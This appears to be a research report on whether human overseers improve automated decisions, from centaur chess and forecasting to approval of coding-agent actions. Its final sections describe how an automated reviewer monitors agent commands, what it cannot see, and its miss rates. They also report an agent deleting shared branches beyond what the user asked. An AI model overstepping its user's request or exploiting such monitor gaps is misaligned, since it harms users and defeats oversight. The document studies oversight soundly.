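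Facebook objected to the experts' 2019 recommendation, arguing that ambiguous posts complicate measures of accuracy. The objection is fair, since some posts may have no clear right answer under the rules. But platforms could measure how common such posts are by having several people, including outsiders, judge the same sample without seeing each other's answers. They could then publish the share of posts that divided these reviewers and the error rate for posts on which nearly all of them agreed.

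## Do humans still make chess computers stronger?

People made chess computers stronger in the 2000s and probably still did in 2014. With today's programs, nearly every top-level game between players who use computers is a draw, so any remaining human contribution is hard to detect.

In *centaur chess*, also called advanced or freestyle chess, a person chooses the moves with help from one or more chess programs (engines). An override is a move that differs from the engine's recommendation. Chess is unusually well suited to measuring whether the person helps, because the result of each game is clear and the same engine can also play alone.

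### The first centaurs

Garry Kasparov introduced the format in 1998 in a six-game match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had 60 minutes per game and a computer running chess software, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. The match ended 3–3, and Kasparov won a short play-off without computers. A columnist in The Independent called the match an "utterly futile exercise". The next year, Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in León, with both players again using engines.

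These matches compared one centaur with another. They could not show whether Kasparov and his engine were stronger than the engine alone.

Eight online freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008 offered a partial test of whether humans make chess computers stronger, because people, engines and teams could all enter. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first using three ordinary computers. Cramton was rated 1685 and Stephen just under 1400, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the tournament. Two versions of Hydra, a specialised chess machine with 16 or 32 processors, went out before the quarter-finals. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the amateurs beat a grandmaster in the final, although he had a strong human partner and computers of his own.

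The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked up to three candidate moves, based on their own experience or on what the engines agreed on. They then each analysed different lines and compared the results across engines whose weaknesses they knew. Stephen had also played hundreds of practice games with the opening they used in the decisive game. In that game, nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move at one point, but the winners moved the queen instead and won. The engines' move might also have won, so the override did not necessarily correct a mistake.

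The final had one win and three draws, which is little evidence of superiority. Still, the amateurs' success suggests that knowing how to use engines could make up for being weak at chess.

Engines playing alone also had good results. In 2007, a 32-processor machine called Mission Control came first among 112 participants in a qualifying stage, then sixth in the ten-player final, which a human-led team won. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently took first place in the freestyle tournaments, but a few winners do not show how much the average person added.

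### Comparing the moves

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, looked at the quality of the moves instead of the results. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he compared 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments with 849 by engines in computer-only events from the same years. He used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to judge every move.

If the two groups had played equally well, each should have supplied about half of the best performances. Freestyle supplied 85 of the top 100 when performances were ranked by how often the moves matched Stockfish's first choice, but slightly fewer than half when they were ranked by average error per move. The two rankings can differ because a team that usually finds the best move may occasionally make a serious mistake.

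The matching score may also overstate how well the teams played. Regan, Biswas and Zhou found in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* that people steer games towards positions with fewer reasonable options, even when they play with a computer. Stockfish's choice is easier to match in such positions. On the other hand, many of the engines with the lowest average error had more thinking time than the freestyle players. The study therefore supports a human contribution in those years, but not a large or consistent one.

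### What a match score is worth

Chess organisations measure strength with Elo ratings, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the score. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If a centaur's rating is *D* points above an engine's, its expected share of the points, *S*, is:

*S* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Solving for *D* turns a score into a rating difference:

*D* = 400 × log₁₀(*S* / (1 − *S*))

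In the Freestyle Battle, an online tournament for 30 experienced players in 2014, participants could choose in each round whether to play as a centaur or leave the game to an engine. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, counted 96 games between centaurs and engines after 18 of the 29 rounds. The centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5:

*D* = 400 × log₁₀(53.5 / 42.5) ≈ 40 points

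That lead is modest, and chance alone could explain it. Treating the games as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to +84 points.

The centaurs also had the white pieces in 54 of the 96 games, and White has the advantage of moving first. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black. With an equal split of colors, they would have scored about 54%, which would reduce their lead to 31 points.

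Equipment mattered too. In 30 of the games, the centaurs faced a private engine on very powerful hardware, and each side won four. Against the other engines, the centaurs scored 58%. Participants typically had two computers running for analysis, and a centaur could compare several engines, so some of the centaurs' lead may have come from extra computing. But the engines playing alone also had human help, because they used opening moves that people had prepared.

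Nickel, who directed the tournament, thought that centaurs were better at choosing promising long-term strategies and exploiting an opposing engine's known weaknesses. But they lost time operating their computers, while an engine playing alone could use all of its opponent's thinking time to prepare a reply.

Some human errors had nothing to do with chess judgement. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014) lists seven games in which a player clicked on or entered the wrong move, which clearly changed the result in three of them. Another player resigned a position that was only slightly worse because he wrongly believed he had blundered.

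Centaurs also missed engine errors. In one game, Erdogan Günes relied on several engines that rated the position as a draw, so he exchanged pieces into an equal ending and missed a queen check that would have won. His opponent had seen the check because he was running a different engine. When Nickel tested the position later, Stockfish took three minutes to find the check, and another leading engine took 80 minutes to rate it as even slightly promising.

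### Almost nothing but draws

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. The last three world championship finals had very few decisive games:

| Final | Finished games | Draws | Decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd, won by Jon Edwards | 136 | 119 | 17 |
| 33rd, 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 10, all because a player died |
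| 34th, as of August 2026 | About 57 of 105 | All | None |

The figures for the 32nd final come from an article quoted on Slashdot, and those for the later two come from Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) and Tani's report for 2026. Ten players shared the 33rd title because each had drawn every game except the one against the player who died.

*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how the human role shrank. Edwards used to win by researching openings more deeply than his opponents. In one game, engines of the time recommended castling, which would have kept an extra pawn but led to an ending that the opponent could draw. Edwards caught the mistake and found a rook move that led to a winning ending. He says the win was too far ahead for the engines to calculate.

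Edwards thinks newer engines based on neural networks have removed most such opportunities. He sees slow manoeuvring when the pawns are locked in place as the main remaining hope. In the 32nd final, he spent 37 moves getting an opponent to advance one pawn, but the game still ended in a draw. He won the title with only two wins, one of which came from a clerical error. Human preferences can also weaken play, and in American Chess Magazine (2023) Edwards warns that playing his favourite defence with Black would risk a loss in correspondence chess.

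The draws could mean that people now add nothing. If an engine already finds moves good enough to draw, a novice who copies them should score about as well as a champion. People still enter these tournaments, but they may simply enjoy playing, so their participation is poor evidence that they improve the moves.

The other reading is that draws hide any human contribution. If neither side makes a losing mistake, even a much better player can't win. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the draw rate in many correspondence tournaments at around 98%. At that rate, a team that won every game that wasn't drawn would score only 51%, a lead of seven Elo points. To rule out luck at the usual 5% level, it would need at least six wins without a loss, which would take about 300 games.

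The second reading is correct that the results can't show a small improvement in the moves. But if better moves never change a result, the person's net contribution to the score is still zero. Better moves might matter more against a weaker opponent, who is more likely to make mistakes under pressure.

We can't tell from the draws which of the two readings is right, because both players are humans using engines. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* suggests a better test, in which the champion's whole set-up plays an unmodified engine operated by a novice. Both sides would need the same hardware and thinking time.

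Such a match would also need fewer draws. Engine championships already reduce them by starting games from risky, unbalanced positions, according to The Spectator. The match could do the same, with each side playing every position once as White and once as Black. Nickel's 2025 article announces a tournament of 78 correspondence games in which a player who draws with more material gets three points and the opponent gets one. This scoring could separate strong centaurs from weaker ones, but the tournament wouldn't compare them with an engine alone.

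### A simulated human partner

Few chess studies measure what a person adds to a computer. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) mapped 84 groups of chess studies published since 2023, and only seven assessed whether people and machines complemented each other.

Shoresh and Loewenstein used a simulated person for the comparison. They paired Maia, a program trained on human games to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. When the two disagreed, a third program, the "manager", chose between their moves. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, as did Maia and Leela on their own.

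When Maia and Leela were about equally strong, Maia alone scored 40% and Leela alone 35%. The best practical manager had learned from the results of earlier games which partner to rely on in different positions, and it raised the team's score to 54%. By the Elo formula, the team was about 100 points stronger than Maia alone.

The researchers then replaced Leela with stronger versions, while Maia stayed the same. With the first of these, the team still did better than Leela alone, but with the next two, neither of the practical managers they tried produced a gain.

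An "oracle" manager, which could simulate the opponent's replies, still improved the strongest teams by using some of Maia's moves. Maia, the weaker partner, therefore still made useful suggestions, but the practical managers could not identify them. No real overseer has the oracle's knowledge, though, and some of the gain might have come from having any second suggestion to choose from, human-like or not.

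A manager that was a strong chess engine did less well than expected. In the evenly matched team, it would have scored 94% playing its own moves, but it scored only 50% choosing between Maia's and Leela's. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it evaluated each move as if a strong player would finish the game, when its weaker partners had to. Real centaurs may do better than these managers because they can analyse a position at length and propose their own moves.

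### The same overseer with a better system

Even if an overseer's abilities stay the same, their value can change as the system improves. Suppose someone corrects 40% of a system's wrong decisions and spoils 2% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 decisions:

| Wrong decisions by the system | Catches | Breaks | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 18 | +22 |
| 48 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | −16 |

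Once the system is wrong less than about 5% of the time, the same habits make the results worse. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, which would lower the share that people catch.

Ciancarini and Pareschi make the same point about chess, calling a person who intervenes in a much stronger engine's choices an "asymmetric error channel". They add that people can contribute in other ways, citing tournament evidence that once strong engines were involved, chess skill predicted results less well and skill in selecting and tuning the engines mattered more. A person might therefore add more by preparing the engine before the game than by overruling it during play.

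How far this applies outside chess depends on the overseer's knowledge and goals, and on the stakes. A chess engine has the full position, so its human partner has no facts to add, unlike a doctor who notices that a patient is short of breath. The human and the engine are also both trying to win the game, whereas a judge may want something different from what an algorithm was designed to do. Finally, a blunder can lose at most one game, so chess cannot show whether an overseer who makes many small decisions worse is worth keeping to prevent one rare disaster.

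## When do people improve on an automated decision, and when do they make it worse?

People tend to improve on an automated decision when they are better at the task than the system or know something relevant that it doesn't. When the system is better at the task and both have the same information, people tend to make its decisions worse.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people working with the AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (*g* = 0.64).

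The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, speed and the quality of a text. Hedges' *g* converts them all to one unit:

*g* = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

The full formula also has a small correction for experiments with few participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The standard deviation describes how much scores vary. If it is 10 percentage points of accuracy, a *g* of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points. The same loss becomes a *g* of −0.46 if the standard deviation is 5 points, so we can't convert a pooled *g* into a number of catches and breaks.

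### The comparison that matters for oversight

The figure of −0.23 compares people and AI together with the better of the two. An overseer's net contribution is the difference from the AI alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues also calculated:

| Experiments | Results | *g* compared with the AI alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | +0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| AI better than people alone | 249 | −0.53 | −0.74 to −0.32 |
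| People better than AI alone | 121 | +2.20 | 1.64 to 2.76 |

By this measure, people helped on average, though the gain could be due to chance. The average combines two opposite effects. The +2.20 mostly reflects the large gain when a stronger person helps a weak system. If a company automated a task because the system does it better than the staff, the relevant figure is −0.53.

An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong included a task of each kind, with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy:

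| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 points |

With the birds, people and AI together did better than either alone, so the participants must have followed the AI in many cases where they would otherwise have been wrong. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the bird experiment did not test it, and the professors of ear medicine are a counterexample. They were the most accurate group without the AI, yet they rejected more of its good advice than the senior residents did.

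### How far this applies to real overseers

In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who watch a system and take over, or who can only block its actions.

Many participants were students or people recruited online, who may have cared less about the outcome than a professional would. However, the average loss compared with the better of the two was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

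Publication bias is unlikely to explain that loss. If journals prefer studies in which people and AI work well together, including the missing studies would make the loss larger. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of such bias in their main comparison, but they did find it in the comparison with people alone, where the results were lopsided in favour of the combination. The results of the comparison with AI alone were also somewhat lopsided, so the true figure may be lower than +0.30.

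A referee raised a different objection in Nature Human Behaviour's published *Peer Review Information*. People supervise high-stakes systems to prevent rare, serious errors, and comparing average performance doesn't measure how well they do so. Vaccaro and colleagues accept in the paper that keeping people who reduce such errors may be worthwhile even where AI is more accurate on average.

The systems are also old. The loss compared with the better of people alone and AI alone was −0.56 in experiments from 2020 and −0.47 in those from 2021, and had disappeared in those from 2022 and 2023, but it reappeared in experiments with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and found that people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the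 two (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The loss shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments, but is still unlikely to be due to chance.

AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this update. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company checked further samples without finding a wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, which is a bigger limitation because the other 397 cannot show whether people improved on it.

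Reviews of medical AI have a similar problem. In the review of 52 clinical studies that Emanuel and his co-authors cite, doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, concludes that most reported benefits for human-AI teams. These findings can both be true if the benefits are measured against doctors working alone.

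### Knowing something the system doesn't

Sales forecasting is a good place to study what people add, because a company's records contain the software's forecast, the forecast after a person changed it, and the actual sales, so researchers can compare the accuracy of both forecasts. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. In three of the four, people's adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it.

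The total of 60,000 forecasts is misleading, because most came from a single retailer that seldom adjusted them. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, reports 66,068 forecasts. The retailer supplied 55,740 and adjusted about 9% of them, while the three manufacturers supplied 10,328 and adjusted about 69%. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives the average share adjusted as 75%, which is roughly right for the manufacturers, but the share across all the forecasts was 19%.

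At the manufacturers, adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin think large adjustments did better because they take courage. A planner who doubles a forecast will have to justify it to senior managers, so they usually have a good reason, such as a promotion that is missing from the software's data. People often made small changes to show that they were doing their job. But the companies didn't assign adjustments at random, and large ones may also do better because planners make them when the software's forecast is far off and there is more to correct.

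Reducing a forecast improved accuracy much more than raising it. More than a third of the manufacturers' upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, which Fildes and Goodwin attribute to optimism about promotions and price cuts. Part of the difference may come from how they measured errors. If a company sells 100 units, a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, while a forecast of 400 is wrong by 300%. Cutting an excessive forecast can therefore reduce the average error more than raising one that is too low. A low forecast can also leave a company short of stock, which holds down sales and makes the forecast look more accurate than it was.

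The retailer's upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%, but its forecasters were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, which is more than the most likely sales. Like a judge who cares about more than the risk of misconduct, they had an aim that the researchers' measure didn't capture. The retailer had never defined what its "forecasts" were, so other managers could easily misread them too.

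Experiments support the idea that whether people improve a forecast depends on the information they have. According to Fildes and colleagues' summary in the 2006 paper, people who adjust a forecast because of a known event such as a promotion usually improve it, provided that the information is reliable and random variation doesn't swamp the effect. People also adjust forecasts when they have no extra information, often because they see patterns in random movements, and this makes the forecasts worse. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in 1995, participants kept doing so even while a display showed them that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) describes a later study in which adjustments for promotions were most useful when the software ignored promotions, so planners will have less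 to contribute if their company adds promotions to the software.

### Why people trust a machine too much or too little

Psychologists have several explanations for algorithm aversion. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* puts the most weight on responsibility. Someone responsible for a decision wants to contribute to it, and approving every automated decision feels wrong even when it would give the best results. People also underestimate accurate systems even after seeing the statistics, and may dismiss advice from an AI that they would accept from a person.

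Fildes and Goodwin add that people readily invent reasons for random events. One day in December 2003, after Saddam Hussein was captured, US government bond prices rose and then fell half an hour later. Bloomberg used the capture to explain both movements. A planner who can explain every rise and fall in sales will find many reasons to overrule the software. Effort can make this worse, because people who work hard at a task tend to overestimate their control over the result.

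Automation bias comes from taking mental shortcuts. Checking a system's output is tiring, and people have little reason to do it when the system is usually right, especially if they are short of time.

*Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, describes an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people improved on some automated decisions and made others worse. The researchers asked 292 students to predict other people's maths test results from short profiles. The students could get estimates from a statistical model or from other people, and didn't know that the two sets were almost identical. When they had to accept the estimate unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time, so they had no general dislike of algorithms. This share rose by 7 percentage points when they could change the estimate.

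The students changed the model's estimates less often than the human ones, which is consistent with automation bias. Their changes reduced accuracy, although the loss for the model's estimates could have been due to chance. They were also less likely to change badly wrong estimates than slightly wrong ones, and when they did, they changed them by less. The planners at the manufacturers showed the reverse pattern. The students probably couldn't tell which errors were large, because they had only a short profile to go on, whereas the planners often knew about a coming event.

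### When the system is rarely wrong

The same people can trust a system too much in some cases and too little in others. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and misleading headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and they were initially wrong, and they kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong.

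| Out of 100 cases | Number | People kept their own answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person's first answer wrong | 21 | 66% | About 14 breaks |
| AI wrong, person's first answer right | 13 | 80% | About 10 catches |

These people rejected 80% of the wrong advice but still did worse than the AI alone, because they had more opportunities to reject good advice than bad. The estimate leaves out people who first agreed with the AI and then changed their minds.

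These people corrected about 45% of all the AI's errors (10.4 out of 23) and replaced about 18% of its correct answers with wrong ones (13.9 out of 77). At those rates, they would improve the results only if the AI was wrong more than about 28% of the time.

People may override a more accurate system less often, which would reduce the damage. The ear doctors overturned a smaller share of their AI's correct answers, but still enough to make its results worse.

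### Time and fatigue

An overseer with too many decisions cannot consider them all. The retailer's four forecasters were responsible for more than 26,000 forecasts each week, which probably explains why they left most of them unchanged.

Tiredness may also matter. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that review meetings tend to change more of the forecasts discussed early, and to accept later ones with little scrutiny once people are tired and feel they have done enough. This is only an anecdote, and the products discussed late may need fewer changes. If it is right, the order of the agenda partly determines which errors people catch. Fildes and Goodwin advise discussing the most important products first. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions all day could tire in the same way, but usually can't choose the order.

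A tired reviewer who approves everything neither corrects the system's errors nor adds new ones. If the reviewer's changes were doing more harm than good, fatigue would make the forecasts better. More time and rest would therefore help only if the reviewer can improve on the system's forecasts.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Having people decide before they see the machine's answer is meant to prevent automation bias. In the ten datasets, people who made their own judgement first tended to stick to it, whether or not the AI was right. The trial of different ways to consult GPT-4 found no clear advantage in having the doctor answer first.

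Berger and colleagues therefore tested a procedure in which nobody has to evaluate the AI's advice. A person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. They simulated this by combining judgements that people had already made without AI. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

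Much of the gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of these cases, about twice as often as people changed their own minds. But the procedure requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and some of its advantage may come from that extra work. A fairer test would also give a second person to those who receive AI advice.

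When the AI was wrong, the procedure did 11.9 points worse than people who saw its advice. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research that combined several people and several AIs on written medical cases. The people and AIs made systematically different errors, so each could compensate for the other. In the ten datasets, using two independent judgements raised accuracy overall, but the errors overlapped enough to make it a weak safeguard against the AI's mistakes.

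### Whether explanations help

Explaining the AI's answer, which might help people recognise when it is wrong, made almost no difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, both with explanations (*g* = −0.25) and without them (*g* = −0.21).

Explaining an automated decision can change how often people override it without making their overrides more accurate. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by De-Arteaga, Schoeffer and Kühl in which an AI predicted from a short biography whether someone was a teacher or a professor, and highlighted the words it had relied on. Some were relevant to the job, such as "research", and others indicated gender, such as "she". Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when it highlighted gendered words, but these overrides were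 no more accurate than the others. Participants had good reason to suspect bias, but an AI that relies on gender can still be right about a particular person, and the highlighting didn't show when it was.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations made people worse at deciding when to rely on AI in many studies. The 2026 update seems more encouraging, because people gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations. But that gain is measured against people working alone, and it may only mean that they agreed with the AI more often, as the car buyers did.

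*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) compared three designs of forecasting software. Showing users the components of a forecast reduced harmful adjustments, but letting users adjust those components led to the most harmful adjustments. Users were most satisfied with the design that explained nothing, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to whether their adjustments help.

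Explanations may work better if people find out afterwards who was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30, −0.18 to 0.48), but this estimate comes from only 24 results. No experiment randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain this. Many real overseers, such as judges who detain people before trial, could not get such feedback.

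### Sending people only some of the cases

If people improve some decisions and worsen others, an organisation can try to send them only the cases they would improve. Hemmer and colleagues (2023), whose experiment is in the 2024 meta-analysis, trained an AI both to classify images and to predict how well a person would classify them. The AI classified the images where it estimated that it was more likely than a person to be right, and sent the rest to a person. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. People improved the result despite being less accurate than the AI overall, because they classified only the images on which they were likely to do better.

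Dividing the work does not always succeed. In another experiment, summaries that an AI drafted and people edited scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own (4.7) but worse than summaries people wrote from scratch (5.8). The 2024 meta-analysis included only three experiments with a planned division of labour, too few for a clear result. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better team performance relative to the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in future experiments, because they examined whether many features of the studies mattered, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

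The weakness of this approach is that the system's own confidence usually determines which cases people see. Suppose the bank's software decides 9,000 payments with high confidence and sends 1,000 doubtful ones to the clerk. If thieves invent a fraud that looks exactly like an ordinary payment, the software will approve it with high confidence and the clerk will never see it. The clerk could judge the doubtful payments very accurately while the new fraud goes through every time.

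Procedures that add a second review only when a person disagrees with the AI, such as the tie-break procedure, also miss some errors. In roughly ten of every 100 cases in the ten datasets, the AI and the first person were both wrong, and because they agreed, nobody checked the case again.

Showing people every case might not solve the problem either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites experiments by Liu and colleagues on three tasks with examples unlike those the AI had learned from. People working with the AI did no better than the AI alone, even though one would expect a person to help with such examples.

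The bank can at least estimate how often its software is wrong about the payments it classifies with high confidence by having the clerk check a random sample of them. The sample has to be large if such errors are rare. Even if a clerk who never makes a mistake checks 300 of these payments and finds no fraud, the true fraud rate could still be as high as 1%, or 90 of the 9,000.

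## Do people who approve an AI agent's actions stop the dangerous ones?

People who approve an AI agent's actions stop some of the dangerous ones, but the share depends heavily on the setting. In the largest test, they stopped about one in seven. In smaller studies, where people made fewer decisions or had longer to think about each, they caught roughly 40% to 60% of the agent's errors. An automated reviewer, a model that checks an agent's actions in place of a person or alongside one, stopped far more than people did in the largest test, so a person adds much less when one is already running.

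### What the person sees

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. One of them is Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, with manual approval, Claude Code pauses before it changes a file or runs a command and shows the user the proposed action, which the user can allow or refuse.

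An approval prompt shows the command but not what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine, but the file could contain any code. The study examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had chosen to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge, and some reports involved both problems. Like aviation accident files, these reports leave out the occasions when someone read the prompt and prevented the damage.

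Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in early 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. Anthropic thinks many users click through by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 200 were dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99.5% of them. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, which is stronger evidence than the approval rate.

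Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions. Actions that can do little harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, run without review. The model reviews the rest in two stages. A quick filter, set to err towards blocking, either allows an action or flags it for a slower second review. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own explanations, which might persuade it to approve something it shouldn't. When the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

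Claude Code's auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). New users therefore don't approve each action themselves unless they change the setting.

### One planted command for each tester

Before changing the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the coding agent in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Auto mode judged the same commands.

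Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one side stopped. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer stopped it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| **Total** | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers caught 143 errors, but the automated reviewer would have caught all but six of them. These six are *marginal catches*, errors that one reviewer stops and every other check in place would have missed. Adding a person to the automated reviewer raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

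The testers were worse at catching the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer missed, which is where they were most needed. They stopped only 5% of these, compared with 15% of the commands the reviewer also stopped. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. Some commands probably looked harmless, so both the testers and the reviewer missed them.

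Stopping six dangerous actions that the automated reviewer missed is a very small gain for the effort. If one action in 200 is dangerous, a person would have to review about 35,000 actions to stop one that the automated reviewer missed.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed level. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but the late commands may also have gone to less careful testers, since people who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of each command at random.

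### How far to trust the result

Anthropic tested its own product and published the result in the article announcing the new default. The company has a commercial interest in agents that work longer without stopping.

A developer whose own project is at risk might read the prompts more closely than testers working in a disposable environment, so the 13.6% catch rate may be too low. It may also be too high, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful command in real work can look like routine cleanup. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few dozen, both catch rates are less certain than one would expect from 1,053 trials. The ear doctors' record of correcting their AI has a similar limitation, since it rested on five photographs.

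These doubts probably don't explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but they make 13.6% a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands a developer would stop at work.

The study also gives no wrong-block rate for the testers, so it can't show whether their approval was worth having. The refusal rate in real use gives a rough upper limit on wrong blocks. Suppose a person sees 10,000 prompts, 50 of them dangerous, and refuses 3% of the 10,000. With a catch rate of 13.6%, about seven of the 300 refusals stop dangerous actions and 293 stop safe ones, or around 43 wrong blocks for each catch. In an earlier test on 10,000 actions by Anthropic's employees, the automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4%. In the example above, it would catch about 44 of the dangerous actions and wrongly block about 40 safe ones, or fewer than one wrong block for each catch. This comparison combines figures from different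 groups of users, and it counts every refusal of a safe action as a wrong block, although the user may have wanted something else.

In a second comparison, Anthropic took sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

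Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose that in every 100,000 sessions, each mode produces six seriously harmful ones, and the systems flag all six. If they flag 95 sessions overall in manual mode and 250 in auto mode, the seriously harmful share of flagged sessions will be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the modes are equally dangerous. The real numbers may be very different, but the comparison doesn't rule out this possibility.

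### When the agent does more than the user asked

The automated reviewer has also missed dangerous actions in real work. In March 2026, Anthropic reported testing the reviewer on 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In one case that auto mode is meant to block, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code, and the agent tried to delete copies on a shared server. The reviewer missed about nine of the 52 actions (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

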